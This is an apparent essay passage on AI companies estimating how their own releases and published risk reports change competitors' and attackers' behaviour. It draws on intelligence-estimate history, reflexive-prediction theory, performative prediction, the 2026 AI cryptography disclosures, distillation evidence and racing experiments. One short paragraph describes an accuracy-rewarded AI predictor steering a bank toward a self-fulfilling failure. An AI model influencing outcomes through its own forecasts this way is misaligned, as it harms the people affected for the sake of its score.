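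In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the agencies' work, found that the analysts had been too confident. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The review was secret until 2015. Gates, who ran CIA analysis in 1984, also wrote later that American intelligence had failed to grasp how anxious Soviet leaders were.

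Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Simon Miles argued in a 2020 article that the exercise didn't bring the two sides close to nuclear war. Even if he is right, the 1984 estimate may have been overconfident, because analysts can dismiss evidence of fear too quickly whether or not the fear would have led to an attack.

Unlike in the Vietnam case, analysts considered whether the Soviets were reacting to American behavior, but they reached a reassuring conclusion that the board later rejected. They could have made this mistake without any pressure. Analysts who knew that their government planned no attack could easily have assumed that Moscow knew it too, which is an example of the shared assumptions on Rovner's list. Ford's point about secret operations may also apply, since analysts who didn't know everything US forces were doing would have had trouble seeing what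 the Soviets were reacting to. An AI company's staff could make a similar mistake if they are so sure of their good intentions that they underestimate how threatening their lead looks to competitors.

### Iraq

In January 2003, two months before the United States invaded Iraq, the NIC completed two papers on what would follow the removal of Saddam Hussein. One covered conditions inside Iraq and the other the effects on the region. Paul Pillar, the senior analyst who oversaw this work, later wrote that the agencies had undertaken it on their own initiative.

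The analysts expected building a democracy in Iraq to be long, difficult and probably turbulent. They thought rival groups might attack one another unless an occupying force prevented it, and that the war and occupation could increase support for political Islam and give terrorists new opportunities. Much of this happened. The agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons three months earlier, so here they forecast the consequences of American action better than they described the threat that was supposed to justify it.

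The papers reached senior officials but had little visible effect on planning. Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored* cites the discounted warnings about postwar disorder as an example of how the government handles information that would limit its choices. Analysts had followed the convention and not advised against the invasion, but officials who had already decided on war could see that the papers made the invasion look worse.

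The agencies reached an even less welcome conclusion the following year. In a passage Pielke quotes in *The Politicization of Intelligence*, Robert Hutchings, who then chaired the NIC, recalls their main message that the insurgency was growing and that the American occupation was the cause, rather than foreign fighters. Hutchings writes that nobody on the policy side wanted to consider this, though he accepts that leaders often have valid reasons for disregarding the council's advice. For an occupying army, the finding was a direct claim about Δbᵢ. If the occupation was causing attacks, counting insurgents alone would not show officials how to reduce the attacks.

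The agencies returned to the question in an April 2006 estimate of trends in global terrorism. They judged that the Iraq war had become a "cause celebre" for jihadists, creating resentment of the United States and attracting supporters to the movement. They also judged that fewer fighters would be inspired to keep fighting if the jihadists in Iraq appeared to have failed. Both sides of the debate over the war could use these judgments, opponents to argue for leaving and supporters to argue for staying until the United States had won.

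After parts of the estimate leaked that September, President George W. Bush declassified its main findings and complained that the leak was politically motivated. He rejected the idea that fighting terrorists had made Americans less safe. The agencies had not quite said that, because they had estimated the war's effect on recruitment without weighing it against every other effect on American security. An AI company's estimate of how much a release speeds up its rivals would have the same limitation, since it would cover one drawback of the release and would not settle whether to go ahead.

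### Iran in 2026

The NIC completed a classified assessment in February 2026, about a week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime* (2026), the analysts considered a limited campaign against Iran's leaders and a broader one that also targeted its institutions. In both cases, they expected the clerical and military establishment to respond to the killing of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei by following procedures that would keep it in power. They thought Iran's divided opposition was unlikely to take control.

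The war began on February 28, and Khamenei died in the opening attack. Iran's senior clerics chose his son Mojtaba as supreme leader eight days later. Price and Jalonick report that he is thought to hold even harder-line views than his father. Early events therefore supported the main judgment, though one outcome isn't enough to judge how accurate the analysts' probabilities were.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the assessment does not seem to have covered sending in ground troops or arming Iran's Kurds to start a rebellion. This is a weakness of the format that worked well for Vietnam. If analysts estimate reactions only to specified actions, a policymaker can choose a different action and argue that the estimate doesn't apply.

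The White House didn't say whether the president had seen the assessment. At the Senate hearing in March, Gabbard wouldn't say whether she had warned him that Iran might attack its neighbors and close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil and gas (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard won't say whether she warned Trump*). She had also written that it was up to the president to decide whether Iran posed a threat. That position goes well beyond the usual convention. Judging foreign threats is the analysts' main job, and a president can decide how to respond to a threat while leaving analysts to judge whether it exists.

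In August, Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026) gave a fuller account, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report. It says that Gabbard briefed President Trump in person before the war and warned him that killing Khamenei could bring to power a more extreme government that was more willing to seek nuclear weapons. She also warned that Iran could block the strait and attack American troops and allies. Israel's prime minister and senior US officials had told Trump, more optimistically, that Iran was weaker than it had been in decades. By August, the strait had been effectively closed to normal commercial traffic for six months, and the Pentagon had recorded 774 American service members killed or wounded, including 18 deaths.

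If this account is right, the president heard the estimate and overruled it. That may have been rational. Davis writes that when analysts call something unlikely, they usually mean the odds are about three to one against it. A policymaker who badly wants the result may think a one-in-four chance is worth pursuing. The White House also listed other goals, such as destroying Iran's missiles and navy. But a decision based on the one-in-four chance should also take into account the harm in the other three cases, and Gabbard reportedly described that harm.

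Michael Rubin, a Middle East specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, attacked the NIC in *The intelligence community fails on Iran* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He called the leak of the assessment blatantly political and said it encouraged Iran to keep fighting by suggesting that the United States couldn't win. He argued that the council's claim to speak for 18 agencies promotes groupthink, since most of them know little about any given subject, and that its officers influence results by choosing who runs each assessment. He also wrote that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had failed to foresee Iranian and proxy attacks on countries as far apart as Cyprus, Azerbaijan and Oman.

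Rubin's concern about the leak is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the assessment was wrong or that its authors wrote it for the public. They finished it before the war, and the press reported it only after the war began. His claim about unexpected attacks fits poorly with the later report that Gabbard warned of attacks on allies in the region. Both could be partly true if the agencies expected such attacks but not over so wide an area.

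Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, told the Washington Post that the assessment sounded deeply informed about how Iran's institutions work. An article in Responsible Statecraft also defends it, arguing that the failure was in policymaking. According to the article, such an estimate need not have stopped the war, but it should have led the administration to choose among its goals and explain what success would mean if the regime survived. The article adds that large cuts to the National Security Council staff had weakened the office that would normally have forced that discussion.

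The case also limits how much fear of dismissal can explain. The NIC produced this unwelcome assessment less than a year after Gabbard fired its acting chair over another one. Some analysts may well be avoiding sensitive subjects, but the threat of dismissal didn't keep this judgment from reaching the top of the government. The system may still be getting worse. The Jerusalem Post reports that the CIA has stopped writing assessments jointly with the NIC, though the CIA says it participates fully. With fewer joint assessments, analysts would have fewer occasions to ask such questions.

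### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

These cases show that analysts can estimate the effects of their own government's actions and are sometimes right. The cases don't show how often analysts are right, because the public mostly learns about estimates that became famous through a leak, a war or an investigation, and many poor forecasts may remain secret. An AI company could copy the Vietnam format by asking its staff to assume a release in March and estimate what its three closest competitors would do by June.

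Policymakers disliked or overruled many of the warnings about Vietnam, Iraq and Iran, while the reassuring answer about the Soviet Union went largely unchallenged inside the government until a review six years later. Leaders of an organization that asks about its own influence are likely to react similarly, so the organization also needs some way to make them respond to an unwelcome answer.

Intelligence analysts usually write for readers with security clearances, so they can be blunt about an American mistake without telling an adversary. A company that publishes its risk report may inform its competitors, which gives it a reason to keep the details in an internal version. Companies have an advantage in knowing their own plans, because a company's risk assessors can ask colleagues about the next release, while intelligence analysts may never hear about a secret military operation. But intelligence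 agencies can spy on foreign governments, and a company has to judge its competitors mostly from public information.

Davis points out that intelligence analysts have no alternative market for their work. If the president and a few senior officials ignore them, analysts have few legitimate ways to reach anyone else who could change the decision. A company's published risk report reaches regulators, customers, investors and outside reviewers such as METR, any of whom can object. But some of these readers could withdraw their money or impose new rules, so the company has more reason to reassure them.

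AI companies also have a profit motive that intelligence agencies lack, because they sell the models whose effects they assess. An intelligence agency may want a larger budget, and its analysts may want promotions, but they don't earn revenue from the policy they assess. If an AI company's staff conclude that a release would dangerously speed up its competitors, acting on that conclusion could cost the company a great deal of money. Staff may anticipate their managers' reaction even if nobody has pressured them, so an AI company's silence about its influence deserves at least as much suspicion as an intelligence agency's.

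The convention is also much weaker in companies. Kent wanted to separate the people who assess a situation from those who decide what to do about it, but Anthropic's chief executive does both when he helps approve the company's risk report. A company that already judges its own policy this way can't explain leaving out an estimate of induced risk by saying that its analysts must stay out of policy.

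## Estimates that change what they estimate

Competitors, attackers and regulators can read an AI company's published risk report, and some may act differently as a result. A prediction in the report may then be reflexive, meaning that publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. Sociologists, economists and philosophers developed the basic theory of reflexive predictions between the 1940s and the 1960s, and computer scientists have since extended it to machine learning.

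### Bank runs, crop prices and elections

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described how a false belief can lead people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, and the bank fails because it can't repay all the depositors who rush to withdraw their money at once. Merton thought this was peculiar to human affairs. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, he points out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet "do not influence its orbit". He also described the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people act on it. For example, if drivers hear a forecast of heavy traffic and stay home, the roads may be clear.

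In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck proposed stricter conditions for calling a prediction reflexive. Whether it turns out true or false must depend on how widely it spread, and the effect must come from people who believed it and acted on it. If a man shouts that an avalanche is coming and the noise sets one off, his prediction isn't reflexive in Buck's sense, because nobody's beliefs helped cause the avalanche. Buck also required something abnormal or unexpected about the way the prediction spread or about its consequences. That condition is too narrow for risk assessment, since a company that expects its report to alarm regulators still has to account for their reaction. Risk estimates are also usually probabilities, not predictions that turn out true or false. Publishing one may cut the chance of an attack from 10 to 5 percent, and that change matters whether or not the attack happens.

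The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in the 1920s that correct public forecasts of the economy are impossible because people react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). If farmers read that the price of a crop will be high, they may grow more of it, and the price will fall. But a forecaster who knows how farmers react can allow for this and publish a price that will still be correct after they read it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections that year. A published poll may lead some voters to support the expected winner and others the underdog, and a pollster who knows the size of both effects can account for them in the forecast.

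### The arithmetic

The simplest version of the argument needs one equation:

outcome = a + b × forecast

Here *a* is the outcome if the published forecast is zero, and *b* is the change in the outcome for each unit added to the forecast. A forecast *f* is self-consistent if it is still correct after people react to it, which means that f = a + bf. Subtracting bf from both sides gives f(1 − b) = a, so:

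f = a/(1 − b)

Suppose an agency forecasts the number of successful cyberattacks on hospitals next year. Hospitals would suffer 40 attacks if they took no new precautions (a = 40), and they prevent one attack for every two in the forecast (b = −0.5). If the agency publishes a forecast of 40, hospitals suffer 40 − 20 = 20 attacks. If it publishes 20 the next year because its last forecast was too high, hospitals take fewer precautions and suffer 40 − 10 = 30.

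Suppose an analyst forecasts the percentage of AI developers who will cut their safety testing, with a = 20 and b = 0.5. Developers who expect others to cut testing are more likely to cut their own. A forecast of 20% leads to a result of 30%, a forecast of 30% leads to 35%, and so on.

| Round | Heeded warning: forecast → result | Race: forecast → result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 → 20 | 20 → 30 |
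| 2 | 20 → 30 | 30 → 35 |
| 3 | 30 → 25 | 35 → 37.5 |
| 4 | 25 → 27.5 | 37.5 → 38.75 |
| Settles at | 26.7 | 40 |

The agency's first forecast looks bad because only half the predicted attacks happened, even though the warning prevented 20. In the analyst's case, half of the final 40 percent of developers who cut their testing did so because of the forecasts. Since every forecast of the race turns out slightly too low, the analyst may instead conclude that the race is worse than anyone thought.

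An accurate forecast may not be the safest one to publish. A forecast of 26.7 attacks would be exactly right, but hospitals would suffer fewer attacks if the agency published 40, and none if it published 80, so the agency has a motive to exaggerate. Exaggerating would probably not work for long, because *b* depends on whether hospitals trust the agency. A more honest solution is a conditional forecast, such as 40 attacks if hospitals take no new precautions. If they do take precautions and suffer only 20, the forecast could still have been correct.

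### When repeated estimates don't settle

In both examples, the forecaster reaches the self-consistent figure by publishing each result as the next forecast. This works because each round multiplies the distance from that figure by *b*. The agency's first forecast is 13.3 too high, its second is 6.7 too low, and its third is 3.3 too high.

If the absolute value of *b* is 1 or more, the distance doesn't shrink. With *a* = 40 and *b* = −1, a forecast of 40 leads to a result of 0 and a forecast of 0 leads to a result of 40, so the forecaster alternates between them forever and never reaches the correct forecast, 20. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 1, the result is always 20 higher than the forecast, so no forecast is correct.

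Merton's bank can behave in a third way. Suppose the percentage of depositors who withdraw their money is twice the forecast percentage minus 20, so a = −20 and b = 2. A forecast of 20 is self-consistent. A forecaster who starts at 25 and changes each forecast to match the last result sees withdrawals of 30, 40, 60 and then 100 percent, while one who starts at 15 sees 10 and then 0. Because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, forecasts of 0 and 100 are also self-consistent. A forecaster can therefore be accurate by predicting either no withdrawals or a full run, and the prediction helps determine which one happens.

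In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system that is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities and can influence the world by announcing them. They call a prediction a fixed point if the system still believes it after announcing it. Suppose a bank would fail if the system predicted failure and survive if it predicted survival. Both predictions are then fixed points, and if developers reward only accuracy, the system has no reason to prefer the one where the bank survives.

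The limits of 0 and 100 also help show that a correct forecast exists. When the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and when it is 100, the result can't be higher. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises, it must equal the forecast at some point from 0 to 100. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used. It holds even where *b* is larger than 1, but it doesn't provide a way to find the correct figure.

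The argument fails if the response to the forecast jumps at a threshold. Suppose a government imposes emergency controls whenever the forecast reaches 50 attacks, and that there will be 80 attacks without the controls and 20 with them. Any forecast below 50 leads to 80 attacks, and any forecast of 50 or more leads to 20, so every possible forecast is wrong.

Critics objected that Simon had treated votes as continuous, although people cast them in whole numbers. This matters little in a large electorate, where a single vote changes the result so slightly that a forecast can still come very close. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) describes a more serious limit. In its model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it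 on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Simon's 1954 result therefore doesn't guarantee that a company can publish a self-consistent forecast of everything its competitors will do.

### Performative prediction

Engineers face the same problem when people use a model's predictions to make decisions. For example, a bank may charge higher interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, and the higher payments may cause some of them to default. The next year's data then differ from the training data, so the engineers retrain the model, and the new model changes the data again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

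They also give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model:

ε < γ/β

Training minimizes a measure of error called the loss. ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, β is how sensitive the slope of the loss is to changes in the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around the best model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which must be below 1. For the one-number forecast above, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the size of *b*, so *b* must be below 1 in size, as before.

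But a stable model can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining settles on the worst possible choice whenever ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β. The same arithmetic can describe a company choosing how much effort to put into a precaution, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the precaution works only if competitors adopt it too. In this example, the benefit is the company's effort multiplied by its competitors' effort, the cost is half the square of its own effort, and competitors always put in three-quarters as much effort as the company does.

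At an effort of 10, competitors are at 7.5, and the company's net benefit is 75 − 50 = 25. If the company treats their 7.5 as fixed, its best choice is to cut its own effort to 7.5. Competitors then fall to about 5.6, and the net benefit drops to 14. If the company keeps cutting this way, both sides approach zero effort and zero benefit, even though each cut is the best response to competitors' current effort. A company that counted its own influence on competitors would calculate its net benefit as a quarter of the square of its effort, and would stay at 10. An AI company that repeatedly adjusts its safeguards to match its competitors' could make this mistake even with perfect information about their current protections.

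Forecasters can sometimes reach a stable point by taking earlier rounds into account. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several past versions settles in more cases than retraining on only the latest data. In the example with *a* = 40 and *b* = −1, a forecaster who averages the first forecast of 40 with the result of 0 publishes 20, which is correct. Averaging doesn't help the bank forecaster, because with *b* above 1 the average still moves away from 20.

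### What an AI risk assessment can leave out

Competitors and attackers may respond to an organization's published risk assessment, to the decision it informs, or to the organization's other conduct, such as earlier releases and spending. Whether an assessor can ignore any of these responses depends on what the assessment claims.

Suppose a company estimates the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack next year, from any source. The chance would be 10 in 1,000 if the company had no influence on anyone. The company's past releases and spending add 4 in 1,000 because they have led competitors to move faster. A planned release would add another 3, and publishing the assessment would subtract 1 because defenders would prepare. With both the release and the publication, the chance is 16 in 1,000.

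If the company only wants to compare releasing the model with not releasing it, it needs the 3, which is the whole difference between the options. It can leave out the 4 if its past conduct doesn't change how others would react to the release. If it keeps the assessment secret, it can ignore the effect of publication, though a leak would bring some of that effect back. To claim that total risk is low, the company needs all three figures, and an estimate of 10 would be too low by more than a third. An assessor who only measures what a model can do today, as CAISI does for Chinese models, needs none of them.

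The effect of publishing an assessment is often the safest to omit, especially when few readers can act on the document. The effect of the organization's other conduct cancels out in some comparisons, but it is easy to underestimate, as American analysts did with their own country's conduct in the 1983 war scare. Anthropic couldn't take this effect as given in its February verdict, because the verdict was about the company's past conduct.

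Reflexive estimation means including the effects of one's own side, and of the estimate itself, in the estimate. An assessor could first estimate what competitors and attackers would do if the company changed nothing, then how they would likely respond to each option. If the company will publish the document, the assessor would also consider what each group of readers could do with it, and revise the estimate until accounting for further reactions barely changes it.

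### Disclosing a dangerous ability

A report that documents a dangerous ability gives defenders time to prepare and regulators a reason to act. But attackers can also learn from it what to try, and competitors can learn that the ability is within reach. Whether the report does more good than harm depends partly on what it describes. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use at the time, so the details gave attackers little immediate opportunity.

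Later that year, AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it.

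Accounts differ on whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems, asked for the pause. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that all three companies stopped at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The agency was also considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings. But on December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

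On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies publicly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and didn't affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

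Neither statement named the weak algorithms, but outsiders soon began to guess. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had also published guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems which encryption methods to remove, including some that websites widely use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda used that list to infer that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He may be wrong, but attackers can read the same list, and the government could hardly tell defenders what to replace without giving attackers a clue.

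Publishing such guidance can still be the right choice. Suppose that without it, attackers have a 10 percent chance of finding the weakness within a year, and defenders will have replaced 10 percent of vulnerable systems by then. The expected exposure is 10 percent of the remaining 90 percent, or 9 percent of systems. If the guidance raises the attackers' chance to 15 percent but leads defenders to replace 60 percent of systems, the expected exposure falls to 6 percent. With that many systems replaced, the guidance would increase expected exposure only if it raised the attackers' chance above 22.5 percent. An assessor therefore needs to estimate how the guidance will affect both attackers and defenders when deciding whether to publish it and in how much detail.

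Saying nothing also has effects once people are watching. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that the companies were hiding results too dangerous to publish, and offered a reason to doubt it. A week later, the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses. Reports of the pause request then spread, giving competitors and foreign governments evidence that the work was important. Private disclosure has effects too. The companies at first told only the government, which reportedly responded by trying to stop the research.

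### Whether to slow the research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports caution about what researchers disclose but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that people come to trust cryptography when repeated attempts to break it fail. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Many others agree with her. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think controls on the research would hurt national security.

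In the notation used earlier, Goldwasser argues that Δbᵢ is small, because a pause in the United States would hardly change what foreign codebreakers discover. The officials who fear theft assume it is larger, because China could learn from American work. The two claims can't both be fully right about the same discovery. If China would find a weakness within a month anyway, stealing it would save China little time and a pause would protect little. If China would need three years, theft is a serious danger, and a pause could give defenders much of that time to replace vulnerable systems, if they already know which ones.

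Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to support their view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is probably true, but a pause could still delay adversaries. The companies also benefit commercially from continuing, and their statement contains no estimate of how long adversaries would need. Still, the value of early warning is a good argument for continuing. Defenders began to hurry because researchers had looked for weaknesses, and a pause years earlier would have left defenders unaware.

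The agencies refer to "the inevitable widespread use" of advanced AI, including by criminals and adversaries. Some such use probably is inevitable, but how soon it comes may depend on American releases, security and research. Anthropic and OpenAI implicitly accept part of this when they promise stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Safeguards on American models reduce direct risk, but they won't stop induced risk, such as a foreign laboratory starting its own search because of the announcements.

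Defenders can also react badly. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems offline. If the upgrade succeeds and no disaster follows, critics may say the warning was exaggerated, as some did after the effort to fix the year-2000 computer bug. A fairer test of the warning would compare organizations that upgraded with those that didn't.

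### Whether reflexivity makes estimates impossible

An assessor may need only a few rounds of calculation to get close to the correct estimate, even though the full calculation never ends. The assessor first predicts how competitors will respond to a report, then how they will respond to a report that includes that prediction, and so on. With b = −0.5, each round of reactions is half the size of the last, and after four rounds the agency's forecast is within 1 attack of the correct figure.

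Even if nobody knows *b*, a rough guess can be more accurate than ignoring reactions, which amounts to setting *b* to zero. In the hospital example, where the true value is −0.5, an agency that ignores reactions publishes 40 and misses by 20. If it guesses −0.25, half the true value, it publishes 32, hospitals suffer 24 attacks, and it misses by 8. If it guesses −1, twice the true value, it publishes 20 and misses by 10.

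The guess does need the right sign. If an agency wrongly thinks warnings encourage attacks and guesses 0.25, it publishes 53 and misses by 40. AI companies can often judge the direction of competitors' behavior more easily than its effect on safety. Anthropic, for example, could estimate how many months distillation saves its competitors and leave open whether that makes the world safer.

An assessor can also use a range. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, describes a retraining method that covers a set of possible responses instead of a single one. If the agency believes that *b* is between −0.8 and −0.2, the self-consistent forecast is between 22 and 33. The figure of 40, calculated without reactions, is outside that range. If *b* could be between −0.5 and 0.5, the forecast is between 27 and 80, and the assessor should tell readers that this range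 is too wide to support a claim that risk is low.

The skeptic is right about cases where the response changes abruptly, because there may be no single correct figure. The agency can still publish both conditional forecasts, 80 attacks without emergency controls and 20 with them, and let the government choose. Attackers who read the forecast and do the opposite are harder to handle. If the agency predicts an attack on one of two equally attractive targets, they attack the other. A forecast of 50 percent for each can still be correct, but it is much less useful to a defender who can protect only one.

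Estimating *b* from experience is difficult because other things change at the same time. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for streams of data by trying to detect changes that a model's own predictions caused. Engineers have plenty of evidence when a model makes thousands of predictions a day, but a company that publishes a risk report every three to six months has very little. It would have to rely mostly on how competitors and attackers responded to earlier releases and announcements, including those of other companies.

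## Evidence on how competitors and attackers respond

Anthropic described its effect on other developers as hard to quantify, mainly because nobody can observe what a rival would have done otherwise. An assessor needs that information to calculate Δbᵢ, the change in the rival's behavior. If a competitor releases a model two weeks after Anthropic does, for example, it may have rushed the release or chosen the date months earlier. Companies and researchers have nevertheless measured parts of Δbᵢ, with very uneven success.

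### Copying

Anthropic's February 2026 post on distillation describes the clearest recorded response to a particular release. MiniMax was in the middle of copying Claude when Anthropic released a new model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to capture the new model's abilities. This response is unusually easy to attribute to the release, because MiniMax couldn't have copied the new model if Anthropic had not released it, and such a large shift within a day is unlikely to be a coincidence.

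Anthropic says it identified all three laboratories with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The post doesn't include the underlying logs, so readers have to trust the attribution. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method and says leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

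Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. MiniMax's total was almost 90 times DeepSeek's, but MiniMax didn't necessarily learn 90 times as much. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gives a developer a training signal for its own model. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. One such exchange may be as useful as many ordinary ones. The counts could also be too high, because resellers mix copying with ordinary customers' requests, or too low, because Anthropic can't count campaigns it didn't detect.

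Anthropic writes that these laboratories' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but gives no figure. It uses this claim to defend export controls, which it has long supported. MiniMax could test the claim by training the same model with and without Claude's answers, but has little reason to publish the result.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones don't supply the missing figure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. We would expect Moonshot to be ahead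 of Amazon if copying Claude had helped it, but Moonshot may also be better at building open models.

### An experiment on racing

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to fall behind, but they can do this to volunteers in a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of ending it.

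The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60 percent, and a player's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and those players chose Unsafe more often.

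The better-known findings come from a later search through 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. In a roughly level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 80 to 90 percent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

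Even this result depends on the method. When the researchers ran the type of analysis they had registered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the increase in the odds fell to about a third and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response may therefore come from pairs in which both players favored Unsafe from the start.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less robust. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way. Players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again, possibly because Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

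Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't establish cause and effect. Their players were also members of the public in a game of about ten rounds. The risk fell only on the player who took it, while a dangerous AI model could harm people outside the company that built it. The experiment gives an assessor some reason to expect competitors to match a visible shortcut, but it doesn't help estimate by how many months a release speeds anyone up or slows them down.

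### Two models of competing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates what rivals would do if one lab slowed down. The model has three labs and covers the period from when AI can automate software engineering for AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

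| | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows sharply | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but only partly. The resulting reduction in risk is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve.

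These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of actual labs. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model can't show that labs are racing, because Gan assumed it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

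Even the direction of the rivals' response depends on an assumption. In the three-lab case, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab is worth without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan sets the ratio at exactly three, so rivals ignore a small slowdown and respond only to a large one. A company using the model to predict its competitors' reactions would first need to know how much they value winning.

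Gan also finds that if every lab immediately published what it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Distillation has a small effect of this kind because it shortens the leader's advantage. Copying might therefore weaken the incentive to race while spreading dangerous abilities. But Gan's result requires complete and instant sharing, and the model omits foreign rivals, who are the main concern with distillation.

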